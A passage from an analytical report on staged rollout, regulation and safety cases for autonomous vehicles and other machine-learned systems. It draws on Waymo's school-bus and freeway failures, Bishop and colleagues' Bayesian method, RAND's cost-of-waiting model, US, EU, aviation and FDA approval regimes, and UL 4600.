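A company can stage software updates in the same way. Waymo's faulty release of August 2025 had reached most of its cars before the first school-bus violation that the company later traced to it. Waymo could have given the release to a tenth of the fleet and compared those cars with the rest. But if the whole fleet has 3,000 school-bus encounters a week, as assumed, a tenth of it would have needed ten weeks to have that many, which is a long time for a company that updates its software every few weeks.

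### What could justify faster growth?

The stages can be longer if the assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference to take account of what engineers already knew. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies this method to staged rollout. The assessor starts with a confidence P that the system has no faults that cause serious crashes. If the first stage passes without a serious crash, the method calculates the lowest confidence consistent with P that a further stage k times as long will also pass without one.

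The calculation needs one more quantity, x, which is the chance that a faulty system would have got through the first stage. The confidence in the next stage is

[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] ÷ [P + (1 − P)x]

Because x is unknown, the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest confidence. If P is 90 per cent and the next stage is five times as long, that value is about 0.69 and the confidence is 94 per cent. This worst case is a system that had a good chance of surviving the first stage but will probably fail in the longer one.

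For 95 per cent confidence in a clean next stage after 10 million clean miles, Bishop and colleagues' figures imply these starting points:

| Length of next stage | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 400,000 miles | 7% |
| 2 million miles | 50% |
| 10 million miles | 82% |
| 50 million miles | 92% |
| 1 billion miles | 95% |

If a rollout stage is very long, nearly all confidence in the system has to rest on evidence gathered before the first mile. That evidence could come from a verified safety subsystem, extensive simulation or experience with similar machines.

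No car on public roads is free of every dangerous fault, but Bishop and colleagues also allow for a failure rate so low that it adds almost nothing to the risk of the next stage. That is still hard to achieve. At the human fatality rate, 50 million miles would produce about 0.5 deaths, so the car would have to be more than 50 times safer than human drivers to bring that down to 0.01. The method therefore suits the early phase of a robotaxi service, or a machine in a mine or factory, better than a large fleet. A single serious crash also destroys the confidence the method has built up.

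The same calculation shows that the faster a fleet grows, the sooner it reaches the limit of the operation that current confidence justifies. In one example, a company runs five vehicles for two years (120 vehicle-months) without a mishap and has enough prior confidence to justify five times as much again, or 600 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to reach that limit, but if the company adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet reaches it in about ten months. If the company instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period of justified operation stays above 15 months, which leaves more time to gather evidence.

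A record of driving without failures is weaker evidence of safety when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through winter and is about to drive in the same city in summer. An assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence of summer safety as 120 failure-free summer scenarios, and further winter driving adds little.

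Koopman rejects staged rollout if clean miles are the main evidence of safety. In a 2022 talk, *SCSC Talk: Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, he argued that this approach exposes the public to undue risk, even when the assessor starts out highly confident that the system is perfect, and that phased releases of updates have the same problem. He would rather base confidence on the safety case. Bishop and colleagues' table partly supports him, because large stages depend mostly on prior confidence, and a safety case should contain the reasons for that confidence. But a safety case can be wrong, and a small first stage limits the harm if it is.

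### What a stage gate needs

A gate is the decision between one stage and the next. Four things distinguish a real gate from a company's growth plan:

1. A stated change in the operating domain or the fleet, such as adding freeways or going from 500 cars to 1,000.
2. Evidence fixed in advance, including the number of encounters and the number of failures that would stop the expansion. Otherwise the company can choose its measure after seeing the results.
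3. Someone entitled to refuse, who does not lose money by refusing.
4. A way back, so that the fleet can return to the previous stage without shutting down.

The evidence also has to record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a runtime monitor that can brake unnecessarily or fail to brake in an emergency. A log with four errors in 50,000 decisions looks good, but if it does not separate the two kinds of error, all four could be missed emergencies. Salako and Muhammad found that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use it cautiously.

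### California's permits

California comes closest to these requirements. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission licenses robotaxi services to carry passengers. The DMV announced revised rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Under these rules, a company must drive at least 50,000 test miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and submit a safety case.

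The 50,000-mile minimum is weak evidence of safety on its own. By Waymo's benchmark, average human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the streets its cars use, or about 0.19 in 50,000 miles. A car with the same rate would have about an 83 per cent chance of completing the phase without an injury crash. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from the safety case and the DMV's judgement of it.

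The rules cover the other parts of a gate better. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists seven kinds of change that require a modified permit, including a change in days of operation. The DMV can refuse a deployment permit unless it is satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules do not define that term, so a company cannot know exactly what result would be good enough. Companies must also report their mileage, system failures and immobilised vehicles, which gives the DMV some of the exposure data that federal crash reports leave out.

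The DMV can now scale back a rollout by restricting a fleet's size, locations, speed or weather conditions. In November 2026, it barred Waymo from freeways but let its service on ordinary streets continue. In 2023, it had suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether. A regulator may act sooner when it can impose a smaller penalty, although one case isn't enough to establish that. The rules may change, because a Californian trade union has promised to challenge them in court and some politicians want to overturn them.

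### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government permit driverless passenger services in named areas, for a limited period and under conditions. For a taxi-like service, the government also needs the consent of the local authority that licenses taxis there, a veto that California's cities don't have. In June 2025 ministers brought the first commercial pilots forward to spring 2026, ahead of the Act's full system of vehicle authorisation, which they planned for the second half of 2027.

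Chinese cities have let robotaxi companies remove the human supervisor in stages. In Beijing, companies moved the supervisor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat and later out of the car, with a new permit for each step. China's industry ministry has also introduced conditional automation in stages. In conditional automation, the car drives itself but a person must take over when asked. In December 2025 the ministry approved a Changan model for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and an Arcfox model for certain Beijing roads at up to 80 km/h. Low speeds limit both the number of failures and the harm from each one. A car has about 2.6 times as much kinetic energy at 80 km/h as at 50 km/h.

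### How fast did Waymo grow?

When it announced a $16 billion investment in February 2026, Waymo (2026) promised to expand with "unprecedented velocity" while maintaining its safety standards. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* and Sherwood News' *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* give figures for its rides and fleet, which the table sets beside the decisions of outside authorities:

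| Date | Waymo's growth | Outside decisions |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 250,000 paid rides a week | |
| November 2025 | Five metropolitan areas; first freeway rides | California's DMV widens the permitted area |
| December 2025 | More than 3,000 vehicles | |
| March 2026 | 500,000 paid rides a week; ten areas | |
| June 2026 | 3,871 vehicles in the freeway recall | |
| November 2026 | 15 areas; over half a million rides a week | California bars freeway driving |

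Waymo staged some of this growth, expanding south from San Francisco in steps from August 2024. FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* reports that the company first offered freeway rides to only some passengers. That limited the number of freeway trips, but the cars faced the full range of freeway hazards from the start. Waymo says its software goes through a formal safety review before deployment, but the company conducts that review itself.

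External approvals were narrower in scope. The DMV's decision of 21 November 2025 opened the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California to Waymo, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025), although San Diego still needed the Public Utilities Commission's approval. The day before, Austin's school district had sent Waymo its list of 19 school-bus violations. This known and continuing failure in Texas did not delay expansion in California, and no federal permit links the two states.

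The speed of expansion matters for failures nobody has yet seen. Waymo had driven about 171 million miles by the end of 2025 and 271 million by the end of June 2026, so in those six months it drove about 60 per cent as many miles as in all its earlier driving. To be 95 per cent confident that a kind of failure not yet seen would not occur in those six months, an assessor using Bishop and colleagues' method would have needed to be 75 per cent confident, before any driving, that it effectively never happens. The freeway construction-zone failures first appeared in April 2026.

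### The cost of waiting

Each gate in a staged rollout takes time, and human drivers continue to kill people in the meantime. Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote RAND's mileage study, and David Groves estimated how delay affects road deaths in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars are 75 or 90 per cent safer. They projected deaths under 500 combinations of assumptions about how quickly people adopt the cars, how quickly the cars improve and how much people drive. In the long run, waiting did not save lives under any combination.

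RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safer than human drivers at release | 10% | About 90% |
| Later improvement | 90% safer by 2035 | Nearly perfect from the start |
| Share of driving reaches 80% | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

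A much simpler model shows where the difference comes from. Each year, the lives saved are

road deaths without the cars × the cars' share of driving × how much safer they are.

If road deaths stay at 37,000 a year, autonomous cars' share grows linearly, and the early cars improve linearly from 10 to 90 per cent safer than human drivers, early release saves about 780,000 lives by 2070 and late release about 400,000. Both totals are below RAND's, which allowed for growth in travel, but their ratio is almost the same.

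Only about 50,000 of the 780,000 lives are saved before 2035, while the early cars are still improving. Most of the advantage comes from the early cars already doing 40 per cent of the driving when the late ones go on sale in 2040.

The result also depends on the early cars becoming much safer. If they stay 10 per cent safer than human drivers, early release saves only about 90,000 lives, less than a quarter of what waiting saves. To match late release, they would have to average about 45 per cent safer over the period. RAND's reason to expect improvement is that the software learns from driving, so more miles make it better sooner. But retraining can make a car worse, and Waymo's school-bus and freeway failures continued after its corrections. Bishop and colleagues warn that a learned system's failure rate could rise and fall after repairs without a clear downward trend.

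The 10 per cent rule is also hard to apply in practice. RAND's earlier study found that detecting even a 20 per cent reduction in deaths would take 11 billion miles, so nobody could confirm a 10 per cent reduction before release. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. Her husband had co-founded Nuro, which develops autonomous vehicles, but RAND states that this did not influence the peer-reviewed report.

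The argument works against demanding near-perfection, but it has less force against staged rollout, which lets the cars onto the road while the evidence accumulates. Gates still cause delay, and in the simple model, delaying the whole early programme by a year leads to about 27,000 more deaths by 2070. An early disaster can cause a delay too, and Kalra herself warned that a backlash could halt the industry. A single crash, and Cruise's handling of it, ended that company's driverless service within weeks. If a backlash delayed the technology by 20 years, there would be about 380,000 more deaths in the simple model. A one-year gate would then prevent as many deaths as it caused if it reduced the chance of such a backlash by about 7 percentage points.

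### Who agreed to the risk?

Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but a cyclist in the next lane has not consented to the risk. Totals of lives saved by 2070 do not resolve this objection, because the people killed in early crashes may not be those saved by later cars.

Defenders can reply that pedestrians never individually agreed to share the road with learner or drunk drivers either, and that lawmakers decide which risks to allow on everyone's behalf. That is a good answer where the affected people's own lawmakers have a say. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Dave Cortese, a state senator from the San Jose area, accused Waymo of taking "a tremendous risk" by expanding as fast as possible with little local control. In the same article, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said she believed society would accept a death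 caused by a robotaxi if companies were open about safety.

The objection is much weaker if the cars make the street safer for people who never chose them. By Waymo's figures, its cars have 86 per cent fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers would have had, so the average cyclist is probably safer beside a Waymo. But the same cars may have increased the risk to children getting off buses in Austin. Consent matters most when the company knows about a failure and the people exposed to it have asked for a restriction, as Austin's school district did.

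### What would a small first stage miss?

An early rollout stage gives no direct evidence about conditions it excludes, and it can end before a failure appears in the conditions it includes. The first construction-zone failure in Waymo's freeway recall report came five months after the public service began, so a three-month first stage would have ended before any known failure of this kind.

The chance of encountering some events depends more on how long a fleet operates than on how many miles it drives. If a city has a major power cut once every five years, a six-month stage has about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Doubling the fleet doubles the miles but doesn't change that chance, so a company can build up a long driving record without experiencing a power cut. CBS News reports that Waymos in San Francisco shut down during a power cut and disrupted traffic during the city's annual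 Fourth of July fireworks.

A failure may also appear only when the fleet is large. After the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo explained that its cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and that a surge in requests had caused delays. In an invented example, 20 remote assistants together answer 40 requests a minute, and during a power cut each car needs help after every five minutes of driving. With 50 cars, the assistants receive about ten requests a minute and answer them at once. With 1,000 cars, they can answer each car only once every 25 minutes, so a typical car drives for five minutes and then blocks the road for 20. The small fleet could have gone through the same power cut without revealing the problem.

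Engineers can look for such failures before they happen by simulating 1,000 simultaneous requests to remote staff and making staff rehearse a power cut. They can also require a minimum number of remote assistants per car before the next stage. California's new rules also let local emergency officials order a fleet out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave, but cars that are waiting for an answer from remote staff or have lost their data connection may be unable to obey.

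## What evidence do regulators require before release?

What a company must prove before releasing an autonomous system depends on the regulator. In the United States, a company can start selling a driverless car without showing any federal official that it waits for a stopped school bus, although some states, such as California, require a permit. In the European Union, a public authority must first examine the car and the company's argument that it is safe. An aircraft maker must satisfy the regulator about how it designed each critical function as well as how the function performs.

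### Self-certification and the Cybercab

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet vehicle standards, which mostly cover equipment and crash protection, such as brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the agency can force a recall but cannot require approval before a launch.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla put dozens of Cybercabs, taxis without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into service in Austin. NHTSA opened an inquiry dated the same day into how Tesla had certified the cars (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. Among other things, NHTSA is asking whether Tesla had decided that some federal safety standards did not apply to the car. The brake standard, for example, requires a "foot control" to activate the service brakes.

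On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions about the Cybercab, to be answered under oath. One asked whether Tesla had certified the car with temporary controls and then removed them, which could break a rule against disabling required safety equipment. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that Tesla asked for eight more weeks, got until 30 October, and marked its whole reply confidential. NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether the reply stays confidential. As of early November, the agency had not said that the Cybercab failed any standard, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, argues in Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* that the Cybercab cannot comply under any reasonable interpretation of the standards.

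Zoox also certified a vehicle without manual controls, in 2022. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes a standoff with NHTSA that lasted about two years before Zoox changed course. In July 2026, Zoox received an exemption that lets it charge for rides but limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year. Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* adds that Zoox had to remove or cover its claims of full compliance. Tesla will not face the 2,500-vehicle limit if its certification stands.

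The Cybercab inquiry is about controls and equipment, so Tesla could win without anyone outside the company learning more about how the car behaves near a school bus. NHTSA separated equipment from driving behavior in June 2026, when it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that people never drive. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) notes that these vehicles would still have to meet the same stopping distances, but that NHTSA called whether a car brakes appropriately in a given situation "an independent question".

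Self-certification has some advantages. The manufacturer knows the design best and remains legally responsible for it, and a new design does not have to wait for officials to learn how it works. The law also forbids a company from certifying a vehicle if reasonable care would give it reason to know the certificate was false. But this rule protects the public only where a standard exists, and no federal standard yet covers driving competence.

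### Pending American rules and bills

NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" for autonomous vehicles and tests to measure them. He hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He wants the tests to be objective so that manufacturers can know for certain whether their vehicles pass. Objective tests are easier to enforce, but a company can train its software to pass them. For example, a car that stops for a bus on a test track may still miss a bus partly hidden by a van.

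The agency's proposals to remove old requirements are further along. During 2026 it proposed changing the rules on wipers, gear displays, tyre labels and brakes for driverless vehicles, and on 23 October it proposed changing the lighting rules too, as Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes. In June it withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme that the previous administration had proposed. Industry comments had suggested few companies would join, and safety groups had objected that a voluntary scheme was too weak.

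The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would forbid the sale of an automated driving system unless its manufacturer had a safety case for it. The bill lists school buses among the things a car must detect and respond to, and would require NHTSA to issue a detailed rule by 30 September 2027. An earlier draft would have made companies submit the safety case to NHTSA, according to Smart Cities Dive. The version introduced in February only requires them to provide it on request, so a company could release a car with a poor safety case that no official had read.

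The BUILD America 250 Act, which would set federal safety requirements for driverless commercial vehicles, passed a House committee in May, but the full House never voted on it. According to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*, Congress will probably extend the existing highway law and leave the negotiations to the next Congress, which convenes on 3 January 2027. Rick Larsen, who will probably chair the committee, has said the committee will not start from scratch, according to Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026). Bills that have not passed by January lapse, so supporters would have to reintroduce the Act.

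### Type approval in Europe

In type approval, an authority examines a vehicle design before the manufacturer sells it. Under the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle must describe the operating domain, the hazards it has identified and how the system deals with them. The authority assesses this material, audits the company's safety management and has the vehicle tested on a track and on public roads. After approval, the company must report safety problems that occur in service.

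A note to the regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative limit. Demonstrating that rate through driving would take 30 million hours without a death, according to the zero-failure formula. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* reports that in November 2026 the EU still allowed only 1,500 driverless vehicles of one model to be registered each year. If all 1,500 ran day and night, they would need about 2.3 years to reach that total. The authority therefore has to decide long before the driving record could confirm that the vehicle meets the limit, and it relies mostly on the company's argument and a limited set of tests.

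The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules approved a global regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026. It sets common performance requirements and assessment methods, centred on a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, physical tests and monitoring in service. The United States, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and Britain supported it. It has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA turns it into a domestic rule, which Covington expects to be a long and uncertain process.

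### What aviation allows so far

Developers of aircraft software normally trace every safety requirement to the code that fulfils it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. This lets regulators check the design as well as the test results. A neural network cannot be traced this way, because no single parameter corresponds to a requirement such as "detect the runway".

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a substitute called learning assurance. Under its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the developer first defines the conditions the learned component will face, then shows that the training and test data cover them. The developer also tests the trained network on data not used in training, and verifies it again once it is running on the aircraft's computer. For a component that finds runways in camera images, the developer would have to state which runways,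 weather and approach angles it covers, and show that the data include enough of each.

EASA divides AI applications by how much authority they take from people. At Level 1, the system assists a person, for example by pointing out other aircraft. At Level 2, a person and the system share the work, but the person remains in charge. At Level 3, the system decides and acts with little or no human oversight. The 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2, as do the first AI rules EASA proposed for consultation, in November 2025. An aircraft system as autonomous as a driverless taxi would be at Level 3. EASA's 2023 roadmap did not expect autonomous airliners before about 2035.

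The US Federal Aviation Administration is similarly cautious. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. The agency plans to start with learned systems and with uses where a failure would do little harm. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, began work on a joint process for certifying learned components in 2019. This standard, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. The standard's first version covers networks that engineers train on labelled examples and freeze before use.

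| | Shown before first use | Who checks | What this means for a stopped school bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| US self-certification | Compliance with equipment and crash standards | The manufacturer, then NHTSA if it has doubts | No federal check that the car waits |
| EU type approval | A safety argument, sound management and test results | A national authority | The authority can question the argument and test the car |
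| Aviation approval | The hazards, the design process and the performance | The authority, which delegates some checks to company staff | The developer would have to trace "wait until the arm folds back" from the hazard to the finished system |

Robotaxi companies can argue that aviation's caution suits airliners better than cars, because pilots are already very safe, which leaves less for a machine-learned component to improve. Design approval can also fail when the regulator accepts a false assumption, as happened with the 737 MAX.

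### Approving medical updates in advance

Freezing a network makes it easier to certify but also stops engineers from improving it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way around this for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave these plans a basis in law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan with the original device, and the FDA reviews both before sale. The plan has to contain:

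1. The changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The protocol for making them, including the data, the tests, the results required and how users will receive the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The manufacturer can then release updates without a new application if they follow the plan. Suppose a device flags possible strokes on brain scans. A plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for a new type of scanner, as long as the retrained version still finds at least 92 per cent of strokes in a separate test set. Extending the device to children would be outside the plan and need a new review.

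Achieving the required result is weaker evidence if the company can keep testing new versions. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the company trains 20 such versions and tests each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a final test on new data.

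A regulator could write such a plan for a driverless car, but the side effects of an update would be harder to contain. A plan that required only better predictions of other road users' movements could have allowed Waymo's August 2025 release.

FDA review before sale has not prevented early recalls. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Patel and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6 per cent, had a total of 182 recalls, about 43 per cent of which came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement. The share without clinical validation (tests of how the device performs on patients or their data) was about 78 per cent for established listed companies and 97 per cent for smaller listed ones, compared with 40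 per cent for private companies.

Recalls appear early in the sample partly because many of the devices were new. A device authorised in 2023 could not have had a recall in its third year by 2024. A high share of the recalled devices lacked validation, but this does not prove that the lack of validation caused the recalls, because many devices that have not been recalled lack it too. Still, the FDA could ask for that evidence before sale and often did not insist on it.

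### What goes into a safety case

EU approval, the UN regulation and the SELF DRIVE Act all depend on a written argument for safety, called a safety case. It begins with a claim, such as "the car illegally passes fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses". The argument explains why narrower claims would together make the main one true. Evidence for the narrower claims can include test results, proofs and driving records. The argument also relies on assumptions, such as that school buses in the next city look like those in the training data. A good safety case also lists the conditions that would require it to be reviewed again.

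This fragment for the school-bus claim uses invented figures. The argument is that a car can pass a loading bus only if its perception misses the bus, its planner ignores the detection, a remote assistant wrongly tells it to proceed, or the car fails to carry out the command to wait. The limits in the last column come from the zero-failure formula, so each test-based limit has 95 per cent confidence.

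| Narrower claim | Evidence | Upper limit on violations per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Perception reports the loading bus | 60,000 logged encounters without a miss | 5 |
| The planner waits if perception reports one | Mathematical proof | 0 |
| Remote assistants do not send the car on | The car asks in 1% of encounters; 900 test questions without a wrong answer | 3.3 |
| The car carries out the command to wait | 300,000 stops without a fault | 1 |
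| Total | | 9.3 |

The total is below 10 per 100,000, as the main claim appears to require, but the fragment guarantees only 85 per cent confidence in that total. Each of the three test-based limits has a 5 per cent chance of error, and these chances can add up to 15 per cent.

A bigger problem is that the company's logs may record an encounter only when the car detects a bus, which would leave out every bus the car missed. Twelve such buses, on top of the 60,000 in the logs, would put the miss rate at about 20 per 100,000, twice the limit for the whole claim. An engineer could check for them by comparing the car's logs with video from cameras on the buses.

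The remote-assistance figures are weak too. Cars ask for help with confusing scenes, so a test on 900 clear pictures provides little evidence of how assistants perform in service. If assistants answer one in 20 real questions wrongly, their errors alone cause 50 violations per 100,000 encounters. An assistant gave this kind of wrong answer in Austin in January 2026. The result also depends on how often cars ask for help. If an update raised the share of encounters in which they ask from 1 to 5 per cent, the limit for remote assistance would rise to 16.7 violations per 100,000 encounters and the total to 22.7, even if the assistants performed no worse.

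The company should reopen the case after any update that affects perception, planning or requests for help, and before it enters a city with different buses or rules. A single confirmed violation should also lead to a review, because the evidence is a record of no violations.

### UL 4600 and Waymo's safety case

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, and Koopman was its principal author. It lists topics that a safety case must address, such as machine learning, the operating domain, maintenance and people's interactions with the machine, and gives examples and common pitfalls. It does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a type of sensor, and a company can leave out some items if it explains why. This flexibility suits a technology that is still changing, but two companies could conform to UL 4600 and accept very different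 levels of risk. The standard requires an independent assessment, but no federal rule requires a robotaxi company to follow the standard.

Waymo described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023). The top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, and the company looks for hazards in the vehicle's design, how it behaves on the road and how the service operates. A 2025 paper by Waymo researchers sets out 12 criteria for approving a software release. The criteria combine predictions of crash risk with other evidence, so a good average alone is not enough for approval. Waymo has not published a full safety case for any release, so outsiders cannot check which evidence it accepted for the August 2025 software.

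In November 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited how it builds and maintains its safety case and how it runs remote assistance. The audits are useful evidence that Waymo has procedures and follows them, but they did not certify that a particular release drives safely. The remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin came about two months later. Good procedures reduce errors without eliminating them, so one error does not discredit the audit, but it shows why an assessor would also want to know how often assistants are wrong.

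### Can a safety case be written to persuade?

The person who writes a safety case has to argue that the system is safe, and usually works for the company that wants to release it. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson objected that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. She proposed that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. The school-bus fragment is open to this bias because every figure in it could be correct even if the logs left out the most dangerous encounters.

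The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had led the work on the safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the case had missed the design flaws behind the fire, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. When BAE Systems handed over the work, about 40 per cent of the hazards were still "open" and another 30 per cent were "unclassified". Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and concentrate them on the main risks.

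Independent assessors, one proposed remedy, can also fail. The Ministry of Defence hired QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser on the Nimrod, and QinetiQ approved the work without checking it properly. An assessor needs time, access to the raw data and the power to refuse approval. It also helps if the regulator chooses the assessor, because a company that pays for the assessment can hire a more lenient one next time.

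*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes making the search for counter-evidence part of the argument. For each claim, the people writing the argument list possible "defeaters", which are reasons the claim might be false, and then refute each one or record it as an unresolved doubt. One defeater for the perception claim is that the logs omit buses the car never noticed, and refuting it would require checking the logs against another source. This makes some omissions easier to see, although the same people may still list only the doubts they can answer. A company could have a separate team look for defeaters and reward it for the flaws it finds.

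UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case is still true. Suppose a fleet meets 3,000 stopped school buses a week, the figure assumed for Waymo, or 12,000 in four weeks. At the claimed limit of one violation per 10,000 buses, it would average 1.2 violations in that time. If the company reopens the safety case whenever it counts four or more violations in four weeks, a fleet exactly at the limit would cause a false alarm in about 3 per cent of four-week periods. A fleet with five times that violation rate would cause the company to reopen the case in about 85 per cent of them.

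Austin's cameras recorded about six violations every four weeks in the autumn of 2025, so such an indicator would probably have triggered a warning in the first month. It would have worked only if Waymo had received the counts promptly and had agreed in advance to restrict its cars. An indicator also has to measure the behavior that the safety claim is about. A crash count would have missed the school-bus fault, because Waymo reported no collisions from it.

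There is little direct evidence that any of these remedies reduces accidents. Leveson noted in 2011 that careful evaluations of safety cases were lacking. A fair trial would be difficult because companies do not build the same system twice to compare two methods of assurance. A regulator could run a smaller test by planting known errors in copies of a safety case, giving the copies to different assessors, and comparing how many errors they find with and without a list of defeaters.
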